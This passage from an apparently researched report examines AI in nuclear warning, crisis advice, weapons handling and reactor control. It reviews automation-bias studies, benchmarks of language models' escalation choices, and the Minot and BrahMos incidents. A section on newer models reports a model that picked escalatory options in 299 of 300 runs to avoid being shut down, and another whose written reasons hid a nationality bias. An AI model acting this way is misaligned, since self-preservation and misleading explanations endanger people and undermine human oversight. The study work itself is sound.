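Telling people when the machine is likely to fail may help more. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope. Their automated adviser was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. As the title indicates, useful communication from the adviser helped students match their trust to its performance, but making it seem more human did not. Missile-warning software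 could similarly alert crews to an angle of sunlight or type of rocket it had never processed before.

*Asking for a human judgement first.* Participants in both the aircraft and face-matching tests had to answer before they saw the advice, and they still followed wrong advice. Requiring an answer first therefore does not prevent automation bias. It might reduce it, but measuring that would require a comparison group that saw the advice first. The requirement would also take time in missile warning. A crew could record its own assessment within the few minutes it already has, but a president with six minutes to decide might not be able to make two separate judgements.

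*Training with deliberate errors.* In Tao's experiment, one obvious AI error brought launches back to the level of the group without AI. This remedy would take little extra effort, since crews could practise it in existing exercises. But the AI was wrong in Tao's final scenario, so distrusting it was always the right choice, and the results can't show whether participants had learned to check the advice or simply to ignore it. A fuller test would include a final scenario in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading.

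*Explanations.* Giving the Israeli soldiers more detail about the supporting intelligence removed their preference for human sources. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations. However, Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation that made a false alarm more convincing would be dangerous, so explanations are more useful when they direct the crew to evidence they can check, such as a raw radar feed.

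*Adding artificial targets.* *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods for reducing misses of rare targets, only one of which worked. Participants searched through short bursts of images in which targets were common, and learned after each whether they were right. They then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms, which would be a serious drawback in nuclear warning. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, artificial targets did no better than a second reader. Using a second, independent reader is closer to what warning crews already do when several command posts assess the same data. Showing artificial attacks on live screens would be a bad idea in any case, as the false alarm of 1979 showed.

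*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that users regularly do their work unaided and rotate between tasks with and without AI. For warning crews, this could mean running some exercises with the classifier switched off. The proposal is reasonable, but no one has yet measured its effect on skills over several years.

### How far the results apply to a warning crew

The direction of these effects probably carries over to nuclear operations better than their size does. People rely on machines with good records in several kinds of task, and trained professionals also miss rare targets. But the effect ranges from undetectable among the Australian cadets to a more than threefold rise in launches in Tao's study. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated advice 60% to 80% of the time even when it was wrong. The figure was about 8% among the West Point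 cadets, and there is no good reason to apply either number to NORAD.

Warning crews have several advantages over the people in most of these experiments. They train together, have experienced colleagues to consult and can often compare independent sensors. Students and members of the public may be new to the task and have little reason to care about the answer. The cadet results suggest that better-prepared users make fewer mistakes, although cadets are students who have never stood a real watch.

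Even studies of experienced personnel leave gaps. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested trained military operators on detecting undersea threats, both rested and after a night without sleep. Because the operators were available only for a short time, they used the automatic aid in every tired session, so the study could not directly measure how much it helped when they were tired. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey recorded their opinions in a classroom, which may differ from how they would act with minutes to decide.

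The frequency of errors is the hardest condition to reproduce. In an experiment, the machine must fail often enough for researchers to count the results. Horowitz and Kahn's adviser was wrong in about half the rounds, and Tao's was wrong in one crisis out of five for the group that came to trust it. A real crew might use a system for a whole career without seeing it make a serious mistake. If constant accuracy increases automation bias, experiments with frequent errors may underestimate how readily such a crew would believe the first false alarm.

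In *Play to prevent* (2025), the European Leadership Network, which also ran the 2026 workshop, called for experimental wargames on military AI. To be useful for nuclear warning, such games would need serving crews, months of reliable advice before the first error, and a comparison group without AI. They would also need attacks that the software missed, since a crew that rejected every alarm would otherwise get a perfect score.

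## Tests of language models as advisers in nuclear crises

How people respond to automated advice matters most when the advice is good. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models on hundreds of thousands of simulated nuclear decisions. They have mostly measured how readily the models escalate, but a leader would need to know more than that about an adviser.

### What an adviser could offer

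Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed an algorithm that would generate arguments, during an apparent attack, that no attack was happening. Engineers would train it on past false alarms. Warning systems already process sensor data quickly, so Sankaran expected AI to add little speed. It could help more by offering another explanation for the alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

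The training plan is the weak point because there are few well-documented false alarms and no real attacks to learn from. A program trained on this record might learn to classify every alarm as false. The crisis alarm in the earlier worked example was 91% likely to be real. If the adviser objects to every alarm, its objections give leaders no information, and the probability stays at 91%. If it objects to 90% of false alarms and only 10% of real attacks, an objection lowers the probability to 52%. But its silence raises the probability to 99%, so leaders would be more inclined to launch in response to the one false alarm in ten that it missed.

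The adviser would also need evidence from outside the warning system, because a realistic test could supply all the sensor data that a real attack would produce (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025).

Other proposals concern the wider crisis:

- Arms Control Association's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* describes the hope that AI could assess intelligence far faster than analysts can, and without anger or fear. The lack of fear may not be an advantage. Petrov said he did not want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war.
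- New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that more decision-support tools could help a president facing an attack warning, because the menu of prepared options is limited.
- Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation commentary that first ran in RealClearDefense, wants models to estimate how an adversary would react to American strikes. In an invented example, a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base leads to a 68% chance of conventional retaliation against Guam and Japan and a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam. Commanders would treat the figures as one input among several.
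- Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, thinks prediction is the wrong goal. Keay would use models to map many possible paths through a crisis, so that leaders could see where escalation tends to run out of control.

Nobody could check Peters's 10% figure without many similar crises to compare it with. Keay's approach avoids that problem. In Keay's simulations, states usually used nuclear weapons first when they were losing a regional war, and the use usually stayed limited. Keay reports that tabletop exercises with people led to similar conclusions, but this agreement is not independent confirmation because Keay had given the model material from wargames.

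### 151 scenarios and 380,000 answers

The largest test so far comes from Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 are about escalation. The rest cover arms control, stopping another state's weapons programme, and deciding whether to start one. For escalation, the test works like this:

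1. A scenario describes a crisis facing an unnamed state.
2. The researchers fill in one of the nine nuclear-armed states.
3. They leave the text as it is, or add sentences saying that the state's survival is in danger and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response.
4. The model recommends one of five options, shown in random order: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening nuclear force, or using it.
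5. The researchers put the same question to the model five times.

Eight American and Chinese models gave about 380,000 responses to 9,514 versions of the scenarios. Nuclear threats or use made up from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of each model's escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

A model's average does not show how widely its answers varied. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. Restraint also varied by subject. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

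The fixed options may explain some of those refusals. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. They chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. The original options did not include asking for more information, consulting allies or signalling privately to the other side, any of which a good adviser might recommend when facing a doubtful alarm.

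### The same question, different answers

All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five runs agreed | Some runs nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
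| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Requiring all five runs to agree is a demanding standard, since a model that gave its preferred answer 80% of the time would give it in all five runs only 33% of the time. At least four runs agreed on 67% of the prompts, and many disagreements were minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. Inconsistent nuclear recommendations are more serious. About 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came on prompts where it recommended something non-nuclear in another run.

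Some of the variation comes from the settings. The researchers shuffled the options for each run and used a "temperature" of 1, a setting that lets a model choose less likely words. A lower temperature would make the answers more repeatable, but it could also hide how close the choice was. A staff officer who asked once would get a clear recommendation and no sign that a second attempt might reverse it. Asking 20 times and showing the spread would take little computing and would at least show which recommendations were likely to change. Consistent recommendations could still be wrong, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

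### The state advised and the wording

The choice of state affected the recommendations more than the added sentences did. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea, 20% of those to Pakistan and 10% of those to the United States, which had the lowest rate. Every model except Claude recommended nuclear options most often to North Korea. France's rate was about as high as Russia's, and China's was slightly below Britain's, so the rates did not divide Western states from the rest.

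These differences may be reasonable. Pakistan's strategy includes threatening early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice that takes this into account should be different for Pakistan. In the smaller "None of the above" sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the differences might also reflect stereotypes, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations. The distinction is crucial for Peters's proposal because a stereotype could exaggerate the chance of nuclear retaliation when a planner asks how North Korea would respond to a strike. The planner might then recommend striking North Korea's missiles first.

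Sentences about national survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. A version that mentioned a smaller, tactical strike affected only DeepSeek, by 5.4 points.

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a ranking of which model is best suited to nuclear decision support. The benchmark has no correct answers, and nobody has yet given the same scenarios to human experts, so a nuclear rate of 8% could be too high or too low.

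### Payne's 21 games

Benchmark questions that end with one answer do not test how a model acts as a crisis continues. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

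On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match it. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them more severe, and only the side responsible was told it was an accident.

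Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The first figure may be too high because it appears to count every action at or above the level of tactical use, and some of the higher levels are only threats. In one game, Claude chose a strategic threat because it put maximum pressure on the opponent "while staying below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated lesser actions by GPT-5.2.

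Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence but still conceded nothing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a test without a deadline could make a model look far more cautious than it would be during a missile warning.

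The games also provide some evidence on Peters's idea of forecasting an adversary's reactions. The models' forecasts were fairly accurate in games without deadlines but were sometimes badly wrong at the decisive moment. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional offensive on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated them into all-out war. The games cannot show whether human leaders would be easier or harder to predict than another model.

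### Why the models escalate

Earlier tests raised similar concerns. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models each run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. Unlike Payne's games and the benchmark, that study compared models with humans, but its models are now several generations old.

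The rules of Payne's game offer one explanation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding usually brought a side closer to losing. But the rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a game about an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) tested the role of objectives more directly. In their wargame, two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute and the AI players set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their design also differed from Payne's in letting players write their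 own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they do not know which difference mattered. The experiment by Rivera and colleagues partly supports the idea that objectives matter, since removing the countries' goals significantly reduced violent and nuclear actions by GPT-3.5, but not by GPT-4.

League and Dawson quote another explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. The two explanations could both be true, since a model could learn aggressive strategies from its training and use them mainly when someone tells it to win.

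Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, shows how much the set-up matters. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. Comparing GPT-5.2's results in three of these tests gives a wide range:

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear weapons |
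|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: recommend one of five options | Use in fewer than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the tactical level in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Reached the tactical level in every game |
| Touchent: told to win, no retaliation possible | Launched in 100% of English runs |

Some of these rates are per decision and others are per game. A game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons, so a model that used them in 2% of independent decisions would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. Even allowing for that, GPT-5.2 looks safe in one test and reckless in another, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of the model.

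Language greatly affected how often some models launched. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to strike, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93% when the model was told to write out all its reasoning in English, but was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Requiring an adviser to think at length is therefore not a dependable safeguard. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

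Simple instructions can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model called Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and lowering its temperature cut the score by 48%. The de-escalation prompt also reduced nuclear actions from 0.08 per country per game to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

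Their result shows that a user can get restrained advice by asking for it, which suggests that Sankaran's adviser would be easy to build. But a user could presumably get aggressive advice the same way. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims or whether restraint was the right response.

### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these tests. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal set of tests on a blog, includes Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models. In one non-nuclear scenario, the model had to decide whether to destroy an enemy missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on the model's side. The strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, 21 of 32 when they came from an invented country, and none of 32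 when they were American.

The model's written reasons never mentioned nationality. It wrote that the strike was proportionate when it played the United States, but that such a strike was hard to justify under the laws of war when it played China in the same situation. A leader who read only one of these explanations could not have spotted the bias. Explanations are one proposed remedy for misplaced trust, but this result suggests they may not reveal why a model recommended something. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern, so the finding does not apply to every new model.

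In another test, five models each managed a minor naval incident and were told that choosing a diplomatic protest would lead to their permanent shutdown. Four almost always chose the protest, but Grok chose sanctions and mobilisation in 299 of 300 runs, although this raised the risk of war. In a nuclear game whose scoring rewarded a surprise strike, Mistral's model attacked even when the opponent had made no threat. These tests were one person's work and used artificial choices, but they give no reason to assume that newer models no longer have the problem.

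### What the tests leave out

In these tests, the models receive a description of a crisis and choose how to respond. None of the tests includes a possibly false warning for the model to check. How cautious or aggressive a model is in such a test therefore doesn't show whether it would notice, for example, that two sensor reports came from the same faulty computer.

The tests also leave out the person who receives the advice. Jensen and colleagues list experiments with human users as future work, and no published study appears to show that advice from a language model improves people's decisions in a nuclear crisis. Tao's small experiment measured only the effect of bad advice. Singer argues in AI Frontiers that leaders would not follow AI against their own judgement. If so, that offers some reassurance about aggressive advice, but leaders would be just as unlikely to follow advice urging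 restraint when they disagreed with it.

More advice may not help. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. If a leader had six minutes to decide, a summary that took two minutes to read would use a third of that time.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame run with language models should inform planning or crisis response unless its users can present an auditable case that it is safe. Until then, Matlin would use such games to look for failures in the models. That seems a sensible use of Payne's games, which showed how a deadline can change a model's behaviour.

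Researchers could feasibly test a model as an adviser by giving trained officers a mixture of real and false alarms, letting half the officers consult the model, and counting how often each group dismissed real alarms or believed false ones. If officers made mistakes in 10% of cases alone and 5% with the model, about 435 independent decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Some of the false alarms would have to be as convincing as the one in 1979.

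## Errors in maintenance, weapons handling and reactor control rooms

People service missiles, move warheads and run reactors every day, and they make mistakes often enough to count, which nobody can do for leaders' misjudgements of a nuclear attack. Weapons work aims for nuclear surety, which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. Two failures, at an American air base in 2007 and in an Indian missile unit in 2022, left enough evidence to trace much of the chain of errors. The nearest source of measured error rates is civilian reactors.

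### Six warheads flown from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, and nobody at either base knew. The Air force was moving cruise missiles between the bases after removing their warheads. The bomber carried two pylons, racks that hang under the wings, with six missiles on each. All twelve missiles should have been inert, but the six on one pylon still had their warheads.

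The mistake began in the schedule, according to Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*. Planners had swapped one pylon for another, and the formal schedule showed the change. But staff worked from informal slides prepared by a junior airman, which still listed the original pylon. A week later, supervisors copied the old entry from the slides into the formal schedule, so by the day of the move both documents listed the pylon with the warheads.

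The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that four groups had to verify the payload before take-off. None did so properly, and staff missed two other chances to stop the move.

| Chance to catch the error | What happened | Automated check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A crew opens the storage shelter | The pylon left after 22 minutes, although a full check takes about 45 | A scanner that reads every payload label before the trailer can move |
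| A colleague phones to say the pylon is not ready | The man who took the call found one schedule without the pylon, then trusted others that listed it | A comparison of the schedule with the workshop's records |
| Munitions control approves the move | The controller did not consult the tracking software, which would have shown the warheads | A block on approval until the record shows inert payloads |
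| The tow crew and the aircraft's crew chief take over | Neither verified the payload | A serial-number scan at each handover |
| The bomber's navigator inspects the missiles | The navigator checked one missile, on the other pylon | A checklist that requires a reading from all 12 missiles |

The warheads sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The crew that came to unload them followed the procedure and found the error. The bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but could have dropped them in an emergency.

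None of the checks in the right-hand column needs AI. The base's tracking software already held the correct answer, so a fixed rule requiring staff to consult it would have been enough. An AI program that compared the slides with the schedule might have caught the mismatch a week earlier, but on the day it would have found no mismatch because both documents contained the same error.

Surveillance cameras photographed both pylons on their way to the aircraft. The inert pylon had a paper sign on each side identifying it as cleared for the flight, and the other had none. Image-recognition software monitoring the camera images could have raised an alarm if the base had had a firm rule about signs, but the Board found no written directive that specified the markings.

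A program that searched inspection records for signs of trouble would have found little. Raaberg reviewed 12 major inspections of Minot's bomber wing since 1996 and saw no clear sign of lax nuclear procedures. The only hint was that a two-person handling crew failed a spot check two months before the flight. The sergeant on that crew did the same job on the day of the mistaken move.

The Board blamed habits that had developed over years. Crews hooked up trailers while the first check was still under way, and some did not think that "verify" meant looking at the payload. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew to sign for bomber weapons by serial number, although it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles. The Board wanted the requirement restored. Software can make such a rule harder to skip once someone has decided to require it.

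### India's accidental launch

On 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force unit fired a BrahMos cruise missile that landed near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu. India first suspected a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August the air force instead blamed three officers for not following standard procedure, Kadidal (2022) reported for Janes, a defence publisher. A government lawyer later told a court that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023).

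The air force's inquiry heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). In its account, the errors ran as follows:

1. The missiles' "combat connectors", which link them to the launcher's controls, were still attached when a convoy was due to leave for an inspection.
2. The convoy commander did not make sure that the crew disconnected them before moving.
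3. The combat crew knew about the connectors but did not stop the launcher's commander from firing.

Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, one of the dismissed officers, disputes his share of the blame. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports his claim that the procedure did not specify who should disconnect the missiles after a routine check. He also says that his commander changed the planned mission without telling him.

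In court papers quoted by Kazmi, a researcher at an Islamabad think tank, Sharma also accused two other officers of "ignoring and over-riding the safety precaution popups" and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force rejected his charges and said one of those officers was not responsible for the unit's operations. Kazmi argues that India fired the missile deliberately, which neither side in the court case claims.

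Software could have stopped the sequence of errors before the convoy left by detecting the connectors and alerting a supervisor outside the unit. It could also have blocked firing during an inspection. If Sharma is right, the launcher did warn its crew and officers dismissed the warning, as American commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. A lock that the crew could not override would have solved that problem, whereas a more sophisticated warning would not. But a launcher must also fire when it receives a valid order, so the procedure has to specify who can release the lock.

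### Proposals for AI in weapons surety

McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, suggest three ways in which AI could improve surety:

- It could monitor suppliers and production for defects, such as a compromised microchip or a wrongly calibrated fuse.
- It could model how weapons would behave in a fire, a lightning strike or an aircraft crash, so that engineers could reduce the risk of an accidental detonation.
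- It could control access to storage sites and flag unusual behaviour by staff.

These are proposals, and the study gives no measured results for them. It also warns that such tools could increase the risk through poor training data, misplaced trust or loss of skill.

The proposals fit the two incidents only loosely. At Minot, authorised people moved the wrong object; nobody broke into a shelter, and no component was defective. Checks on custody and inventory would therefore have been more useful than checks on identity. In a similar case in 2006, the United States mistakenly shipped components of land-based nuclear missiles to Taiwan, according to the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I Report*.

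### How analysts estimate human error

A human error probability is the number of errors people make in a task divided by the number of times they attempt it. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) recorded 22 errors in 518 tasks in a digital control room experiment, a human error probability of 4.25%. If the tasks were independent, the true value probably lay between about 3% and 6%. The uncertainty is larger than that because one participant did 87 of the tasks, which suggests that only about six people took part.

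Many of the errors were mundane. Three were clicks on the wrong window or button, three were values copied wrongly, and two were failures to identify the right reading. Two displays had easily confused labels, "0 KBE DW101" and "0 KBE DW001".

Serious errors are too rare to count this way, so analysts build up the probability from parts. *NuHF Claw* (2026), which describes an AI system for guiding operators through procedures, uses two parts. One is the chance that a task takes longer than the time available, *P*t. The other is the chance of a mistake in understanding or judgement, *P*c. The task fails if either happens. If the two are independent, the chance of failure is

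1 − (1 − *P*t)(1 − *P*c).

*NuHF Claw* describes the time operators need with a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a spread of 0.28. Suppose a task typically takes 10 minutes and the operators have 15. These times and the other figures in this table are illustrative.

| Case | Runs out of time | Mistake in judgement | Task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.4% | 1% | 8.3% |
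| AI cuts the typical time to 8 minutes | 1.2% | 1% | 2.2% |
| The same AI, but it sometimes misleads operators | 1.2% | 8% | 9.1% |
| No AI, but 20 minutes available | 0.7% | 1% | 1.7% |

In this example, the AI makes the task safer only if the rate of mistakes in judgement stays below about 7%. Five extra minutes would help slightly more than the AI, without that risk.

Analysts have traditionally relied on experts to estimate the probability of human error, according to *Rancor-HUNTER* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2025). Simulator data can replace some of those estimates. *Empirical Data Collection of Operational Scenarios* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared professional operators with students on a simplified simulator. Students are easier to recruit than operators but may make different mistakes.

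The same arithmetic shows why four checks failed at Minot. If each check missed 4% of errors independently, all four would miss only about one error in 390,000. But if the first missed 4% and each later check caught only half of the remaining errors, one error in 200 would get through. The checks at Minot were far from independent because the crews all worked from the same wrong schedule.

### Trials of AI support

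*Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports the clearest measured benefit, from an experiment in a simulated control room that was not specifically nuclear. Two groups had digital procedures and alarms ranked by importance, and one of them also had AI decision support. The group with AI responded faster in two scenarios, and in one of those it was also more accurate and faced fewer alarms. The study claims benefits only "in certain situations".

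By contrast, in a repair experiment reported in *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance*, technicians without any diagnostic aid finished fastest, in about 390 seconds on average. Those with an AI aid were slowest, and the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. Workload did not differ significantly. Consulting an aid takes time, so it may slow people down on faults they could quickly find themselves.

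Researchers have tested AI for reactors more thoroughly on data than with crews. Cho and Lee (2026) report in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that diagnostic models generally classify known faults very accurately. But the models can behave unpredictably when a fault was not in their training data or when a broken instrument sends a false reading. They may also perform worse in a real plant than in the simulator that supplied the data.

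Cho and Lee therefore designed a display that offers several possible diagnoses, each with a confidence level and reasons. It also shows whether the instruments seem to be working, whether conditions meet the criteria for starting the plant's abnormal operating procedure for the diagnosed fault, and how long remains before the reactor shuts down automatically. This would let operators challenge the AI instead of accepting a single answer. Their paper covers only the display's design, and its effect on errors has not yet been measured.

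*NuHF Claw* reports mental workloads of 100, 70 and 80 out of 100, produced by a computer model of three operators during a shutdown at a plant where one control room runs two reactors. No working crew has yet tried the paper's system. The figures suggest which operator might need help most, but they don't show that AI would help.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests language models on the exam that American reactor operators must pass. The paper argues that a passing score would support using a model as a "digital co-pilot" for a licensed operator. A pass would show that the model knew the material, but not whether an operator would notice the model's errors.

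### What plants use and what regulators expect

The main distinction in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) is between AI inside the control loop, where it affects the reactor in real time, and AI outside it. Andreas Bye works on the Halden project, a long-running international programme on reactor safety and human error. The table combines his account with the studies above and one recent demonstration.

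| Use | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring equipment to plan maintenance | Machine learning in use |
| Searching and sorting reports of past incidents | Language models in extensive use |
| Filtering alarms, diagnosing faults or guiding operators | Designs and experiments |
| Adjusting reactor power | Demonstrated on a research reactor |
| Emergency shutdown | Not ready for AI, in Bye's view |

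In a demonstration at Purdue University's research reactor in Indiana, a team in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power automatically, and nobody on site moved the control rods, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The American Nuclear Society's *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* explains that the system used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The task was to smooth out small fluctuations in power, which is much easier than managing an accident.

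Bye argues that safety requirements should be the same whether or not a system contains AI. Engineers can limit a small controller's inputs and outputs, test it thoroughly and rely on a separate safety system if it fails. Language models are harder to approve. Bye contrasts an AI that is right 94% of the time with the failure rate required for reactor control, around one in a million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about three million trials without a failure.

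Regulators are still exploring what real-time uses of AI they would accept. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which participants considered a hypothetical AI system that monitors a plant in real time. For high-stakes decisions, they recommended several layers of protection, such as checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physics models, or using the AI as a second opinion beside conventional methods. In the United States, the NRC began a simulator project in 2012 to measure how operators perform with new control-room designs, and it has a strategic plan for reviewing AI tools.

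### Why routine work seems safer

Maintenance was a common example of beneficial AI at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Presenters were less worried about AI when people could check its output and did not have to act on it quickly. It also helps that maintenance crews often learn soon whether a repair worked and can usually undo a mistake. Replacing a working pump on bad advice, for example, would waste money but would not start a war.

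These are good reasons, but none guarantees safety. The crews at Minot had time to check the missiles but did not do so. AI could make this worse if managers shortened inspections because they had a reliable tool.

Feedback can also be slow. Bye warns that a maintenance error may leave a hidden fault that appears only when operators need the equipment. A missed defect can be just as dangerous. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that boric acid, leaking for years, had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressure. An AI that compared signs of corrosion over time might have found the damage sooner, but one that learned to treat those signs as normal could have delayed the discovery.

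Control room operators have less time, and a misleading display can do harm within minutes. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a panel light showed only that the control system had sent a valve the signal to close. Operators thought the valve was shut, but it had stuck open, and part of the reactor core melted. The light was a very simple aid, so the danger does not come only from complex software. An AI diagnosis that relied on the same signal could have made the same error and presented it more convincingly.

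Some steps in routine work cannot be undone either. India could not call back its missile, although the Air Force could recover its warheads from Barksdale. McDonnell and colleagues, unlike the workshop, list the operation and maintenance of nuclear forces among the uses of AI that could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on the details.

### Applying the evidence to weapons

The reactor studies are a better guide to weapons handling than to a president's decision, because reactor work and weapons handling both consist of repeated steps with a known right answer. That also makes AI for weapons handling far easier to test than missile-warning software. If crews made errors in 4% of checks and a new tool halved that rate, about 1,140 independent checks with the tool and as many without it would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A base could run these checks in exercises with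 dummy payloads.

Predictive maintenance may transfer less well from reactors to weapons. A reactor's pumps run for months and produce steady data on wear. A missile or warhead spends most of its life in storage, and many of its parts operate only when someone fires it, so engineers would have fewer failures to learn from and fewer chances to check predictions. Supporting equipment such as trucks, generators and cooling systems is more like a reactor's and would be a better place to start.

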